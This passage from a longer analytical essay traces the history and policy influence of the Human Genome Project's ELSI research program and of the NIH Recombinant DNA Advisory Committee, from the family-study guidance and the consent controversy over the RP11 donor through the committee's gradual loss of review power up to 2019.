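In its 1992 report, the House committee accepted that the ELSI programs were well designed to support research but complained that they "had no process" for getting recommendations to Congress. It wanted part of the grant money to fund an advisory commission. At a hearing the year before, Representative Bob Wise had asked Healy how a good legislative idea from an ELSI study would reach Congress. She said that the studies were independent and open to everyone, but that any proposal that needed legislation would have to go through an assistant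 secretary and the health secretary and then, if appropriate, to the White House. Hanna doubted that a recommendation would get through those steps unchanged.

Hanna called the program a missed opportunity. She thought its basic flaw was that it had no authority over policy and no clear way to tell policymakers what it learned. It was also slow. The center began funding trials of screening for carriers of cystic fibrosis in late 1991, but by early 1993 the test was cheaper and more accurate and much of the debate had died down. Still, she credited the trials with setting a useful example for clinical research.

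The harshest charge is that Watson meant the program to be weak. Andrews reported that he told a meeting on genetics policy that he had hoped for a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done", with Shirley Temple Black, the former child film star, in charge. Andrews had resigned in protest, and Watson may have been joking. But in office he pushed for a skeptic on the working group, urged the group to be more active, and suggested that ethics spending could rise to 10% of the budget. The remark is not enough to prove that he designed the program to fail, but the working group clearly lacked formal power, whatever he intended.

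Juengst concedes most of the facts and disputes what follows from them. The program had no authority to make policy, he writes, and should not have wanted any. Its job was to build up a body of knowledge and a community of people who could use it. He called this an "un-commission". His argument has three main steps:

1. Commissions come and go, and politics constrains them while they last. Grantees can follow an issue for as long as the funding continues, and have more freedom to say what they think.
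2. A commission's remit excludes problems that nobody foresaw. Scholars can pursue them anyway. His best example is the ethics of studying families with inherited diseases, which was on neither the working group's priority list nor the menu of grant topics, but which ended up in federal guidance.
3. Policy gets made in many places, including hospitals, professional societies and legislatures. A loose network can approach each of them in its own way, so it does not need a single official channel.

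On this view, the working group should have been a hub where grantees met policymakers. Juengst warned that by turning it into something like a commission, the project was preparing to play "its critics' game" on terms it could not meet.

Later events partly support his view. The working group failed soon after it took on more of a policy role, while the grants continue. But the grants were backed by law and the group was not, so their survival is weak evidence about which model is better. His best example also involved officials who wanted advice. If a sponsor does not want advice, an un-commission has no power to hold up the program or require a response, and must rely on someone outside the program to take up the argument.

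Dolan and colleagues come down between the two sides. They would rather have agencies outside NIH make national policy, but they point out that before the program there was almost nothing to read on the social effects of a new technology. They also think it would be a mistake to make ELSI research prove a direct effect on policy. (Dolan worked at a center that the program funds.)

### The program after the working group

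The community that Juengst wanted did take shape. From 2004 to 2024, NHGRI funded 11 centers of excellence in ELSI research, each for four to ten years. Anstice and Kaufman (2024), in *Analysis of the Impact of NHGRI’s Centers for Excellence in ELSI Research*, counted 518 papers from the centers. Of the 152 trainees they tracked, 24% later won NIH grants for ELSI research and another 34% went to work in related fields. Both authors worked at NHGRI, and they acknowledge that NIH never required an evaluation while the centers were running. The figures show that the centers trained people who stayed in the field, but not whether any genome program changed its plans.

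DOE's program was always more fragile. In 2000 one employee ran it alongside other duties, and the advisers asked for more staff and a new joint planning group. The joint group was never formed, and DOE eventually closed its grant program.

NHGRI's communications office, which told researchers and the public about the program, was among the institute's first losses of 2025. Zachary Utz, then the institute's archivist, writes in Contingent Magazine's *The Losses* (2025) that the government disbanded the whole office on April 2, along with the genome project's archive. Fierce Biotech's *Director of National Human Genome Research Institute departs* reported that the director, Eric Green, had left amid mass federal layoffs. Two acting directors followed, and in August 2026 NIH chose Judy Cho, a former member of the institute's advisory council, to lead it.

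The grants have continued. NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026) proposed only minor changes to the main ELSI grant announcement in May 2026. The announcement's four research areas are the design of genomic research, the use of genomics in health care, people's values and beliefs about genomics, and the role of institutions. A critical study of genomics could probably fit under the third, but whether to pursue genomic research at all is still not a priority.

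In *Inside Extramural*, Carolyn Hutter, then the acting director, named the impact of genomics on society as a continuing part of the institute's focus (Hutter, 2026). She also explained that the institute was increasingly paying for several years of a grant at once, partly because it had fewer staff to manage grants. Unless the budget grows, paying in advance initially leaves less money for new projects.

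The institute's budget may well shrink. According to Hutter's *Director's Update* (2026), Congress gave it $663.2 million for fiscal year 2026, and the President asked for $620 million for 2027, 6.5% less. A percentage set-aside falls along with the science budget. A 6.5% cut to the $23 million that ELSI received in 2021 would be about $1.5 million.

The outside advisers, organized since 2012 as the Genomics and Society Working Group, have had the hardest time. The group advises on research priorities, the balance of grants and the best use of limited money and staff (Fullerton, 2023, *Genomics and Society Working Group*). It normally meets every quarter, but NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) records only two meetings in the year to May 2026. In September 2025, members reviewed an analysis of the more than 600 projects the program had funded in 35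 years. At the same meeting, staff said they could not update the institute's website and did not know whether the institute would keep one. In January 2026, members asked whether the council they advise would get new members, and urged the institute to tell researchers that it still valued ELSI research and still had money for it.

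## What the ELSI program changed in genome research and in law

The ELSI program could not stop a genome study or change a law, so any effect it had depended on people who could. Five episodes are documented well enough to check for such an effect. Much of the record comes from people who ran the program: Juengst, and Boyer and McEwen (2026), in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*. Their accounts are reliable on who met whom and when, but less so on what would have happened without the program.

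### Rules for studying families

Researchers looking for a disease gene often needed blood and medical histories from many relatives, who might live far apart. The federal rules on research with people did not cover the problems this caused, such as whether a researcher could ask one relative to recruit another, or whether someone who withdrew from a study also had to be removed from the family tree.

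In February 1991, scientists and members of patient support groups raised such questions at a conference that the ELSI program funded. The program then funded a June 1992 meeting, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, to find out how research teams were handling them. Each team had made up its own rules and was convinced that it was right. The teams disagreed about whether to disguise a family tree before publishing it, and whether participants were entitled to early results that might turn out to be wrong.

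The association suggested consulting the NIH office that interpreted the federal rules for institutional review boards. In October 1992 that office and NIH's genome center brought together geneticists, ELSI grantees and ethicists. Within a year the office turned their suggestions into a new chapter of the guidebook it sent to every review board in the country.

NIH's *Human Genetic Research* (1993), the new chapter, warned boards not to assume that a study was low-risk because it only drew blood and took family histories. Participants could lose insurance or a job over the results, or learn of relatives they had not known existed. The office compared four ways of recruiting relatives and found a drawback in each. For instance, a patient who invites the relatives shields them from pressure by the researcher, but may press them harder because he wants to know the results. Researchers were to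 decide in advance who would learn what, and to let participants decline information about themselves. The rules let people leave a study but did not cover the blood and data they had already given, and the office had no firm answer on what to do with these.

Juengst reports that the University of Utah, Johns Hopkins and NIH's research hospital heard rumors of new guidance and wrote policies before the chapter appeared, and that these policies were stricter than the chapter. An alliance of support groups turned the guidance into a brochure for its 200 member organizations to distribute, with questions families could ask researchers.

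This was a change in conduct, and the ELSI program probably caused it. Geneticists had been studying families for at least the 20 years that the federal rules had existed, but review boards had no common guidance until the program paid for two meetings on the subject. The boom in gene hunting might have prompted such guidance later anyway. But the three institutions were reacting to an office with authority over review boards, and the ELSI program had no such authority. Juengst's evidence is also about rules, and does not establish that researchers then treated families differently.

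The discussion spread to stored tissue. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention realized that they had been turning blood from a national health survey into cell lines for genetic studies without asking the donors. After joint workshops with NIH, a group that included ELSI researchers recommended in 1995 that anyone reusing stored samples get new consent or a formal waiver. Boyer and McEwen recall "sometimes explosive" deliberations and complaints from other researchers about cost and delay. They write that the recommendations became the foundation for many of today's consent procedures, but that another cause was how much easier it has become to identify a person from supposedly anonymous DNA.

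### Whose DNA the project used

To sequence a person's genome, the project's scientists first broke the DNA into fragments of roughly 100,000 to 200,000 base pairs (the genome has about 3 billion of these paired chemical units). They usually inserted each fragment into a bacterium, which copied it as it reproduced. The resulting collection, called a clone library, held one person's whole genome in pieces, and laboratories around the world could work from identical copies.

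For years, when people asked whose genome would be sequenced, the scientists answered that it would be nobody's in particular. *Whose genome is it, anyway?* (1996), a report in the journal *Science*, quotes one maker of DNA clones as saying, "We spent many years pooh-poohing the question." In the spring of 1996, project members learned that several DNA libraries already in use had come from donors who had not given informed consent, and that no review board had overseen the work.

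Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project*, an investigation based on more than 100 archived emails, letters and other documents, describes some of these donors. One was a 19-year-old who had died by suicide and whose family had given the body to science but had not specifically agreed to this use. Another was the husband of a laboratory technician. Pieter de Jong, who built libraries at the Roswell Park Cancer Institute in Buffalo, New York, made four of them from his own blood.

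In August 1996 Collins and Patrinos issued joint NIH and DOE guidance on choosing DNA donors, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Part 1, Overview and Progress* (1997) reprints in full. A review board had to approve new libraries before work began. Laboratory staff were not to be donors, because they might feel pressure to volunteer and because the choice could look elitist. Consent forms had to explain that donors could not withdraw their sequence once it was public. The guidance also called for "two way" confidentiality, meaning that nobody should be able to link a donor to a sequence and that donors should not know whether the project had used their DNA. Human Genome News' *DOE, NCHGR Issue Human Subject Guidelines* (1996) listed the use of several donors first among its principles.

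The ELSI program deserves part of the credit for the guidance. According to Boyer and McEwen, the scientists at first saw no significant problem in relying on one anonymous person, but people in the ELSI community pointed out the risks to that person and their relatives. They call the guidance the first direct contribution by the program's ethics experts to the daily work of genome researchers. The Department of Energy also lists the ELSI working group's consent guidelines alongside the agencies' own.

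Project leaders had other reasons to act, however. Federal policy already called for review boards to oversee such research, so part of the guidance only told laboratories to follow existing policy. Undark found that leaders also worried that a donor might go to the press. A June 1996 email, apparently from Melvin Simon of Caltech, warned that donors could not sign away their property rights, so only using DNA from several donors or keeping donors anonymous would make it hard for one of them to claim the sequence. The safeguards protected the project as well as the donors, which probably made them easier to adopt.

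### How one donor came to supply most of the draft

In March 1997 de Jong advertised in the Buffalo News for 20 volunteers. A genetic counselor numbered their blood samples without recording whose was whose, and de Jong picked one man's and one woman's at random. According to the consent form, the researchers expected "no more than 10% of the eventual DNA sequence" to come from any one volunteer. De Jong believed the project would combine ten new libraries.

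RP11, the library made from the man's DNA, was ready by August 1997 and was of good quality. De Jong had not finished the next library by May 1998, when the biologist Craig Venter founded a company, Celera, and promised a human genome by 2001. That September the public project moved its deadline up two years, to 2003, and promised a working draft by 2001. By then its leaders were leaning toward taking 60% to 90% of the sequence from a single library, and they preferred RP11.

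On September 20, Collins wrote to senior staff that the 10% wording made him uneasy. He noted that the word "expect" technically did not forbid using more, but asked, "how far can we push this?" Nobody knew which of the ten male volunteers was RP11, so getting new consent would mean asking all ten and hoping that none refused.

In October, Collins joined a conference call with the chair of Roswell Park's review board. According to a participant's notes, he said that a 10% limit would devastate the project's momentum. On October 27 the board voted unanimously against trying to find the ten men. It reasoned that an expectation was not a guarantee, that a search would be difficult and could endanger RP11's anonymity, and that delay would be unethical because so many patients stood to benefit from the genome.

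The project's leaders chose RP11, and a local review board let them exceed the 10% limit without telling the donors. The ELSI working group no longer existed, and its successor does not appear in Undark's account of the decision. The project did consult an ethics body, the review board, but only after the sponsor had called the board's chair and described the consequences of a refusal. Paul Appelbaum, a specialist in medical ethics and law at Columbia, told Undark that such a call risks undue influence on the board. Collins agreed that the call was unusual, but said the situation justified it and denied pressuring the board.

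Participants still disagree about the reason for the change. Collins and Eric Green, a later director of the genome institute, mainly cite the difficulty of joining sequences from different people. Robert Waterston, who led one of the main sequencing centers, considers that a minor issue and says the race with Celera left no time to wait for other libraries. "We were panicking," Patrinos said. The project itself seems to have been partly responsible for the shortage of alternatives. In the month of the board's vote, Simon's team at Caltech told DOE that it had finished one new library and had material for another, but had heard there was no longer much interest.

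| What the 1996 guidance called for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Several donors for the first complete sequence | RP11 supplied just over 74% of the draft published in 2001 |
| No link between donors and sequences | The counselor kept no record of whose sample was whose |
| No donors from laboratory staff | New donors came from the public, but de Jong's DNA still made up more than 9% of the draft |
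| Only small contributions from the old libraries | Six of the eight main libraries were old ones, each supplying between 1.6% and 4.3% |
| The sponsor's approval of consent forms before recruitment | In September 1998 Collins wrote that a colleague had "uncovered" the 10% wording |

The guidance therefore changed how the project found new donors, but its plan for a mosaic lasted only about two years. Collins was right that the guidance set no limit on one person's share, though it did warn that relying on very few people would raise the risk of exposure.

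The confidentiality rules, a safeguard meant to rule out contacting donors again, also worked against the donor RP11. Anonymity became one of the board's reasons for not asking him. *The perverse legacy of participation in human genomic research*, an ASBMB opinion piece, argues that this secrecy stopped him from weighing the risks and benefits for himself. He might, for example, carry a variant that raises his risk of a treatable disease.

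Most of the experts Undark consulted doubted that RP11 had suffered concrete harm. Anyone with a matching DNA sample could identify him as easily from 7% of the sequence as from 70%. But Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, thought the 10% figure was a substantial part of the form's promise of confidentiality. He would have started by checking whether the ten men were in the phone book. Maynard Olson, who led one of the project's laboratories, wrote in November 1998 that he was "deeply distressed" to see a genome center's director arguing that the form "did not really mean what it said".

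The outcome was different for another clause in the same form, which had donors give up any claim to profits from their DNA. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services objected to it in July 1997, citing binding federal regulations that forbid consent forms from waiving legal rights, and it had been removed by August. By 1998, nobody with any power over the project was defending the mosaic.

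### The Human Genome Diversity Project

The Diversity Project comes closest to a change of direction. Population geneticists proposed it as a sequel to the genome project, to collect DNA from 500 isolated indigenous populations and keep it for research on migration, ancestry and evolution. The historian William Schneider had an ELSI grant to study how blood researchers had written about race before the Second World War. At a workshop on the plan's ethics in March 1993, he predicted that the project would meet political opposition in the Third World.

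Juengst writes that the forecast was accurate and that NIH and DOE both "demurred" on supporting the project. Only the National Science Foundation's physical anthropology program was interested in going ahead before the organizers had better relations with the people they planned to study. He presents this as an example of ELSI helping to "put the brakes on a juggernaut".

That probably gives the workshop too much credit. Schneider, a historian, predicted the opposition, but both agencies would have heard indigenous groups' protests anyway. Boyer and McEwen bring up the Diversity Project because of the accusations of biopiracy (taking biological material from communities without fair terms) that plagued it.

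The timing is consistent with the workshop having had some influence. Juengst cites a statement Collins made to a Senate committee on April 26, 1993, about a month after the workshop, as evidence of the agencies' position. If the protests gathered force only later, the forecast may have made officials cautious early. But no earlier budget or plan shows that NIH or DOE intended to pay for the project, so they may have turned down something they never wanted. It is safest to call this a postponement to which the workshop may have contributed, with the protests as the stronger cause.

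ELSI advice had a clearer effect on a later project, the International HapMap Project, which was about to begin in 2001 and also compared DNA from different populations. Boyer and McEwen report that ELSI researchers insisted on consulting each community as well as getting consent from each donor, and that they helped decide which populations to include and what to call them. The consultations slowed the project and frustrated some of its geneticists. Sponsors seldom accept a delay just for appearances, so this looks like a real change in how the research was done. The accusations against the Diversity Project had presumably made the geneticists more willing to listen.

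### Waiting for the results on cystic fibrosis

A child develops cystic fibrosis, a serious lung and digestive disease, only if both parents pass on a faulty copy of the same gene. A carrier has one faulty copy and is usually healthy. Once researchers began to identify the mutations, doctors could in principle offer a carrier test to everyone. Most experts doubted that the health system could do this competently, particularly after the badly run sickle cell screening of the 1970s.

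In 1991 the ELSI program called for research on carrier testing, and it later funded seven studies. The investigators, who met periodically as a consortium, studied whether people wanted the test, how the results affected them and what kind of counseling helped. The American Society of Human Genetics, the main professional body in the field, urged caution about carrier testing until the studies were complete.

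The results were the basis for a 1997 NIH consensus conference. Professional colleges of obstetricians and medical geneticists then used the conference's recommendations for their practice guidelines, which Boyer and McEwen call the first direct use of ELSI research in clinical policy. The professions still needed the data in 1997, although Hanna had complained that much of the debate was over by 1993.

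This changed what doctors' organizations recommended but not the program's sequencing. It is harder to say whether the studies also delayed mass screening. The society already favored pilot studies, so it might well have urged caution even without the ELSI grants, though it would have had fewer studies to wait for. A professional society's statement also cannot stop a laboratory from selling a test.

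Other parts of NIH copied the approach. The ELSI program and the National Cancer Institute set up a second consortium, on tests for inherited cancer risk, and the institutes for heart disease, mental health and child health began similar work. Juengst thinks the lasting precedent was judging a genetic test by its effects on families as well as its accuracy.

### Employment, insurance and patents

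The best-documented legal effect concerns employment. The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts employers' use of medical examinations in hiring. In 1991 the ELSI working group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the Act, whether the Act would prevent genetic screening. Cook-Deegan (1994), in *Bibliography for GENE WARS*, records that the group urged the commission to limit health inquiries. The commission at first replied that the Act covered only diagnostic tests, because a test for carrier status or future risk does not identify an existing disability.

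The commission, ELSI grantees, a Senate committee and the Justice Department then argued for three years. By April 1995 the commission had reversed itself and agreed that the Act covered all genetic testing before employment.

This episode provides most of the evidence needed to trace the program's influence, including a dated request and an official body, independent of the sponsor, that initially refused it. The program raised the issue, but its grantees had powerful allies who helped bring about the change. Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI with influencing Congress to extend the Act, but the 1995 change was to the commission's interpretation of the law, which a later commission could revise more easily than a statute.

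The working group created a task force on insurance that included insurers, consumer groups, state officials and ELSI grantees. The task force concluded that the only secure way to prevent genetic discrimination was to stop basing health coverage on individual risk. Nancy Wexler, the working group's chair, briefed Hillary Clinton on the recommendations at an awards dinner, and the administration put them into its 1993 health reform bill. One genome scientist complained that if the group wanted to reform health care, Clinton should pay for it.

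The bill failed, and it is also weak evidence of influence because the administration wanted universal coverage for many other reasons. In 1996 Congress passed a narrower protection that stopped insurers from treating a genetic risk as a preexisting condition in someone who was not ill. Dolan and colleagues list this among the laws to which ELSI research contributed, but the task force's link to it is much less clear than its link to the employment commission.

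The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 prohibits health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. Boyer and McEwen say the ELSI program's early work on discrimination provided a foundation for the law. That is plausible, because ELSI scholars had been describing the problem since the early 1990s. DOE also paid for a model genetic privacy law, which Maryland legislators took up as a bill in 1995.

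But the Act came 17 years after the working group's letter to the employment commission, which leaves time for many other causes. The Act protects genetic information specifically, whereas the program's own task force had argued that the line between genetic and other health information was becoming indefensible and that policymakers should abandon it. ELSI scholars may have helped persuade Congress that there was a problem, even though Congress chose a different remedy.

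The program's link to legal change is most indirect in the patent case. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled against Myriad Genetics, which held patents on two genes linked to breast cancer, and so overturned the accepted practice of patenting human genes. According to Dolan and colleagues, ELSI research informed a report by the health secretary's advisory committee on genetics that became part of the evidence in the case. Boyer and McEwen concede that the program had little effect on patent policy until 2004, when it began to fund larger research centers, one of which, at Duke University, took a leading part. The research contributed to the case, but the report's presence in the evidence does not establish that the research caused the ruling, because the justices might have ruled the same way without it.

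## Giving a panel approval power: the NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

From the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, scientists at institutions with NIH funding could not put new genes into a patient until a public committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), had voted on the experiment. The ELSI program never had that kind of power over genome research. NIH later ended the RAC's votes on experiments but kept the committee running for another two decades, so its history covers the same panel with and without that power.

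### How guidelines could bind without being law

When biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, many feared that a dangerous new microbe would escape from a laboratory, and they postponed some experiments until they knew more. Robert Stone, then NIH's director, created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974. Its first big task was to write safety guidelines. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014), the committee relied on a February 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where scientists had sorted experiments by risk, matched precautions to each kind and decided which should still wait. Early plans reserved a third of the committee's seats for people from outside science, such as ethicists and theologians.

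NIH issued the guidelines in 1976. Some officials in its parent department wanted formal regulations but lost the argument, so the guidelines never had the force of law. Compliance was instead a condition of funding. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that an institution that took federal funds for any recombinant DNA research had to follow the guidelines in all such research, including privately funded projects. Universities therefore had good reason to monitor their own scientists, since one careless laboratory could endanger the whole university's grants.

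A company that took no NIH money could ignore the committee. Few did, partly because a trial at any NIH-funded hospital had to go through it anyway.

The other way to avoid the rules was to work abroad. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, by altering the genes in their bone marrow. His university's review board had turned the experiment down, and the Institute of Medicine reports that he went abroad to avoid NIH's committee as well. Cline defended himself by saying he had a unique combination of skills, according to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*. NIH imposed a severe penalty by barring him from funding, but he had already treated the patients.

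Members of Congress introduced several bills to replace this arrangement, which would have turned the guidelines into regulations, extended them to private research, or given the job to a national commission. None passed, and *Innovation in biosafety oversight* attributes this partly to the success of the guidelines. Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi (2021), in *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, likewise write that the committee's offer to review experiments on people forestalled a new regulatory agency in the 1980s. Even sympathetic sources, then, give some support to the charge that panels head off regulation. But this panel could hold up an experiment much as a regulator could, so the public gave up less than it would have for a panel that could only give advice.

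### From application to approval

By 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, and the committee was running short of work. That year a presidential ethics commission published *Splicing Life*, a report on human genetic engineering, which suggested that the committee review experiments that put DNA into people. NIH's director, James Wyngaarden, agreed in 1984, and NIH then appointed a 15-member working group to do the first round of each review. Walters, an ethicist who later chaired the group, and his colleagues list its members as four laboratory scientists, three clinicians, three ethicists, three lawyers and two experts in public policy, so scientists and doctors held fewer than half the seats.

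The group wrote a document called "Points to Consider", with more than 100 scientific and ethical questions for researchers to answer. It was ready well before anybody submitted a trial. A study then went through five stages:

1. The researchers' own institution reviewed the plan, through its institutional review board and its biosafety committee.
2. The researchers sent NIH the plan, with written answers to the questions.
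3. The working group, later renamed the Human Gene Therapy Subcommittee, examined the plan and could ask for more data.
4. The full committee considered the subcommittee's recommendation at a public meeting and voted.
5. NIH's director issued the official approval, based on the committee's decision.

The last stage kept the committee formally advisory, as federal law required, but in practice its vote decided whether researchers could enroll a patient. The researchers also needed permission from the FDA, which first asserted authority over gene therapy in 1984.

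### What the first approved study had to supply

Steven Rosenberg, a surgeon at NIH's National Cancer Institute, had spent years trying to treat cancer with patients' own immune cells. He now wanted to add a marker gene, which was not itself a treatment, to some of these cells so he could track them through the body. Rosenberg (2021) writes in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* that NIH's director refused to accept a divided vote on the study in October 1988. Rosenberg's team supplied more data, and a second vote on December 9 went 13 to 0, with one abstention.

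The Institute of Medicine attributes part of the delay to the researchers, who were reluctant to produce safety data that the reviewers wanted because they feared that doing so would hurt their chances of publishing it.

The approval requirement worked. The team had a reason to withhold the data but handed it over because the study could not start otherwise. This was only a small change of conduct. The study began with better evidence of its safety, but its aim stayed the same. The director also deserves some of the credit because he rejected the split vote. The FDA might have demanded the same data on its own, although in private.

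Public attention was another reason for care. In 1983, the activist Jeremy Rifkin had organized 51 religious leaders and theologians against altering human reproductive cells, and he later sued over Rosenberg's study. The first patient received marked cells on May 22, 1989.

The second study the committee approved tested gene transfer for severe combined immunodeficiency, an inherited disease that leaves children with almost no defense against infection.

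In these years, the NIH committee was reviewing work by some of NIH's own scientists. One of them, W. French Anderson, had sat on the working group that wrote the questions before he brought the committee data from his own gene therapy research. A panel with approval power needs members who understand the work, and in a new field those people may well be the next applicants. The delay to Rosenberg's study suggests that the committee was not lenient with NIH colleagues, but it is only one case.

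### Research the committee would not consider

Most gene therapy alters somatic cells, such as those in blood or muscle, and the changes die with the patient. A change to the germline (eggs, sperm or the cells that produce them) could pass to the patient's children. The working group had almost finished its questions before it decided whether to make a formal statement about germline changes. During a lunch break on April 1, 1985, a scientist, an ethicist and a lawyer from the group drafted a paragraph. After some editing, it said that the committee would "not, at present, entertain proposals for germ-line alterations". Walters and colleagues traced the text through every later revision and found that the refusal stood until April 2019.

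This looks like the committee's clearest influence on the direction of research, since in practice NIH did not fund such trials. In April 2015 Francis Collins, then NIH's director, quoted the refusal when he explained why NIH would not fund gene editing in human embryos.

However, Collins gave two other reasons, either of which might have been enough: federal law already barred spending on research that creates or destroys embryos, and nobody could legally proceed without an application to the FDA. NIH also gave up very little by refusing in 1985, when approved trials of ordinary gene therapy had not yet begun. Walters and colleagues write that the group wanted to create a safe haven for somatic research by making clear to the public and the press that it was reviewing only that. The paragraph was partly restraint and partly legitimation, because it closed off one line of work and made another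 easier to defend.

The refusal did not apply to privately funded research, for which the committee could offer only a voluntary review. Since 2016 Congress has forbidden the FDA to acknowledge applications for trials that would produce heritable changes. This ban also covers private sponsors, so it is a much stronger barrier than the refusal was.

The guidelines later also ruled out proposals for gene transfer before birth, and the Institute of Medicine reports that NIH did not fund this research. The refusal may have deterred researchers from planning such trials.

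### How the committee lost its vote

In the early 1990s researchers began submitting far more protocols, many of them similar to ones the committee had already seen. A trial at several hospitals could also need approval from several sets of local boards. The committee introduced a faster procedure in 1993, but the complaints continued.

In 1995 NIH and the FDA agreed that the FDA would be mainly responsible for reviewing gene therapy, while NIH's committee would publicly review only novel protocols. A group of outside advisers to the NIH director similarly thought that year that gene transfer still deserved public scrutiny but that the committee didn't need to review every trial.

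Harold Varmus, NIH's director, went further in 1996 and proposed abolishing the committee. He knew it well because he had been one of the laboratory scientists in the 1984 working group. NIH wrote in its notice that it had steadily given up oversight of parts of the field as they "reached maturity". After public opposition, NIH kept the committee but took away its power to approve or reject individual protocols.

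Researchers at NIH-funded institutions still had to submit their plans to the committee and complete its review, but they did not have to follow its advice. Under the procedure in place by 2013, NIH staff sent a summary of each plan to the members, who could comment on it and say whether it raised issues that called for a public discussion. The researchers heard within 15 days whether the committee had selected their trial for public discussion. If it had, they answered written questions, gave a talk of 15 to 20 minutes at one of the quarterly meetings and took questions from the members. NIH then sent them a letter with the committee's findings and sent a similar letter to the local boards.

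These letters could still stop or change a trial, but only if another body adopted the committee's objections. Local boards had the power to refuse a trial, and they often relied on the committee's recommendations. The FDA also took the recommendations into account.

The committee also discussed fewer trials, with the share of protocols that went to public review falling from 100% in 1992 to 37% in 2002 and 20% in 2012. Some of this fall is expected as new trials come to resemble earlier ones, so it is not a measure of lost influence. The committee may do more good by concentrating on the unfamiliar protocols than by reviewing all of them.

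### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial run by James Wilson's group at the University of Pennsylvania. Investigators then found conflicts of interest among the researchers and problems with how serious side effects were reported and how the FDA shared information with NIH and its committee.

One of the committee's members persuaded it to start reviewing reports of side effects in the early 1990s, and from 1997 NIH published tables of them with the minutes. But after Gelsinger's death it emerged that many gene therapy researchers had been sending the required reports to the FDA and not to NIH. This is a serious weakness in rules that depend on funding. Researchers could not easily skip a review they needed before starting a trial, but once the trial was running, NIH had no similar way to make sure the reports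 arrived.

The failures that investigators found give only weak support for blaming the death on the committee's loss of its vote a few years earlier. The committee had voted on trials before they began, but it lacked information about trials already under way. The FDA had more of that information but had to keep most of its files on unapproved products confidential. Because the work was split between a regulator that met in private and an adviser that met in public, the public body knew less.

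The reforms that followed gave the committee better information but did not restore its vote. In 2000 NIH moved the public review ahead of the local ones, so that a university's board could learn of problems such as a flawed consent form before making its own decision. In 2004 NIH and the FDA opened a shared public database of gene transfer trials, which covered more than 1,000 protocols by the summer of 2013. Every quarter, a group of the committee's clinicians reviewed all serious side effects that a trial might have caused and looked for patterns across trials. Congress held hearings but passed no law.

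### Was the review worth its cost?

NIH eventually asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, whether gene transfer trials still needed a review that no other field had. In December 2013, the institute's committee concluded that most did not.

The Institute of Medicine first noted that, after decades of research, the early fears of new infectious agents, accidental changes to the germline and harm to bystanders had not come true. It also described the overlapping roles of NIH's committee, the FDA and the local boards as "arguably redundant". Gene transfer no longer seemed exceptional either, since nanotechnology and synthetic biology raised comparable uncertainties and had no such committee.

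The complaint about delay is harder to assess. By then four-fifths of researchers learned in about two weeks that they did not have to appear in public. But every applicant still had to prepare a separate set of documents for NIH. The institute suggested that the committee use the file researchers already submitted to the FDA, which would have removed much of the burden without ending the review.

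However, the committee discussed trials in public, while the FDA, the review boards and the biosafety committees met in private. Other scientists and future volunteers could learn from the discussions, and local boards, which might see a gene therapy trial only occasionally, got expert advice. The institute acknowledged these benefits and credited the committee with earning public trust. It also proposed the committee as a possible model for overseeing other new technologies.

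The charge of redundancy is therefore fair when applied to checks for physical risk, though a second check can catch what the first one missed. It is much weaker when applied to public discussion, which nobody else was providing.

The institute recommended a public review only when the other bodies could not judge a trial adequately and at least one of three further conditions held:

- the trial would use a vector (the carrier, often a modified virus, that takes the gene into cells), genetic material or delivery method for the first time in people;
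- its safety data came from a new and unproven laboratory or animal model;
- it might have toxic effects that were not widely known and that other reviewers would struggle to assess.

All three conditions concern physical safety. The committee could still review trials that raised social or ethical concerns, but only if NIH's director chose to send them. An ethics panel that needs its sponsor's permission to take up an ethical question has lost much of its independence. In a May 2014 statement, NIH accepted the recommendations, and Collins argued that they would reduce duplication and delays (NIH, 2014).

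### The end of protocol review

NIH put the change into effect in 2016. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* reports that the local boards would now also decide whether a trial met the criteria for review. Until then, the committee's members could call a trial in for discussion if enough of them wanted to.

Public reviews then became rare. In August 2018 NIH proposed to end them, along with the requirement to submit protocols. One commenter noted that committee members might have chosen to review more trials if given the opportunity. This is a good objection, because low demand from local boards, which had to admit that they could not judge a trial themselves, is poor evidence that public review had nothing to add.

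NIH received 43 comments, few of them wholly for or against. Most of the favorable ones welcomed the end of double reporting. People who worked in ethics and oversight were more likely to stress the need for an open forum, and some argued that new gene-editing methods had brought new unknowns. Others wanted local biosafety committees to be able to ask for help with difficult trials, especially those involving children.

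NIH made the change on April 26, 2019, with few alterations (NIH, 2019). It replied that the FDA had by then licensed gene therapies, that reviewers could handle the remaining risks as they did in other clinical research, and that there was not enough evidence to justify "unique oversight" for this field. It argued that letting biosafety committees refer trials upward would undermine their authority. NIH also stopped updating the public database of trials because it no longer received the protocols.

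| Period | Trials discussed in public | Who selected them | Effect of the committee's view | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1980s to mid-1990s | All, at first | Nobody; review was automatic | The director's approval rested on it | Institute of Medicine |
| Late 1990s to 2016 | 37% in 2002, 20% in 2012 | Mainly the committee's members | Advice to researchers, local boards and the FDA | Institute of Medicine |
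| 2016 to 2019 | Few | Local boards | Advice | NIH |
| Since April 2019 | None | No one | None on individual trials | NIH |

The committee's refusal to review germline proposals lapsed at the same time, months after the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. Walters and colleagues point out that a statement about what a committee will not review has no effect once the committee is gone. They propose that a bioethics commission appointed by the president publicly evaluate any future germline trial while a regulator reviews the technical side. This would restore open discussion but move it outside the agency that funds the research.

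### What became of NExTRAC

NExTRAC, as NIH renamed the committee, worked under a new charter that covered emerging biotechnologies in general.

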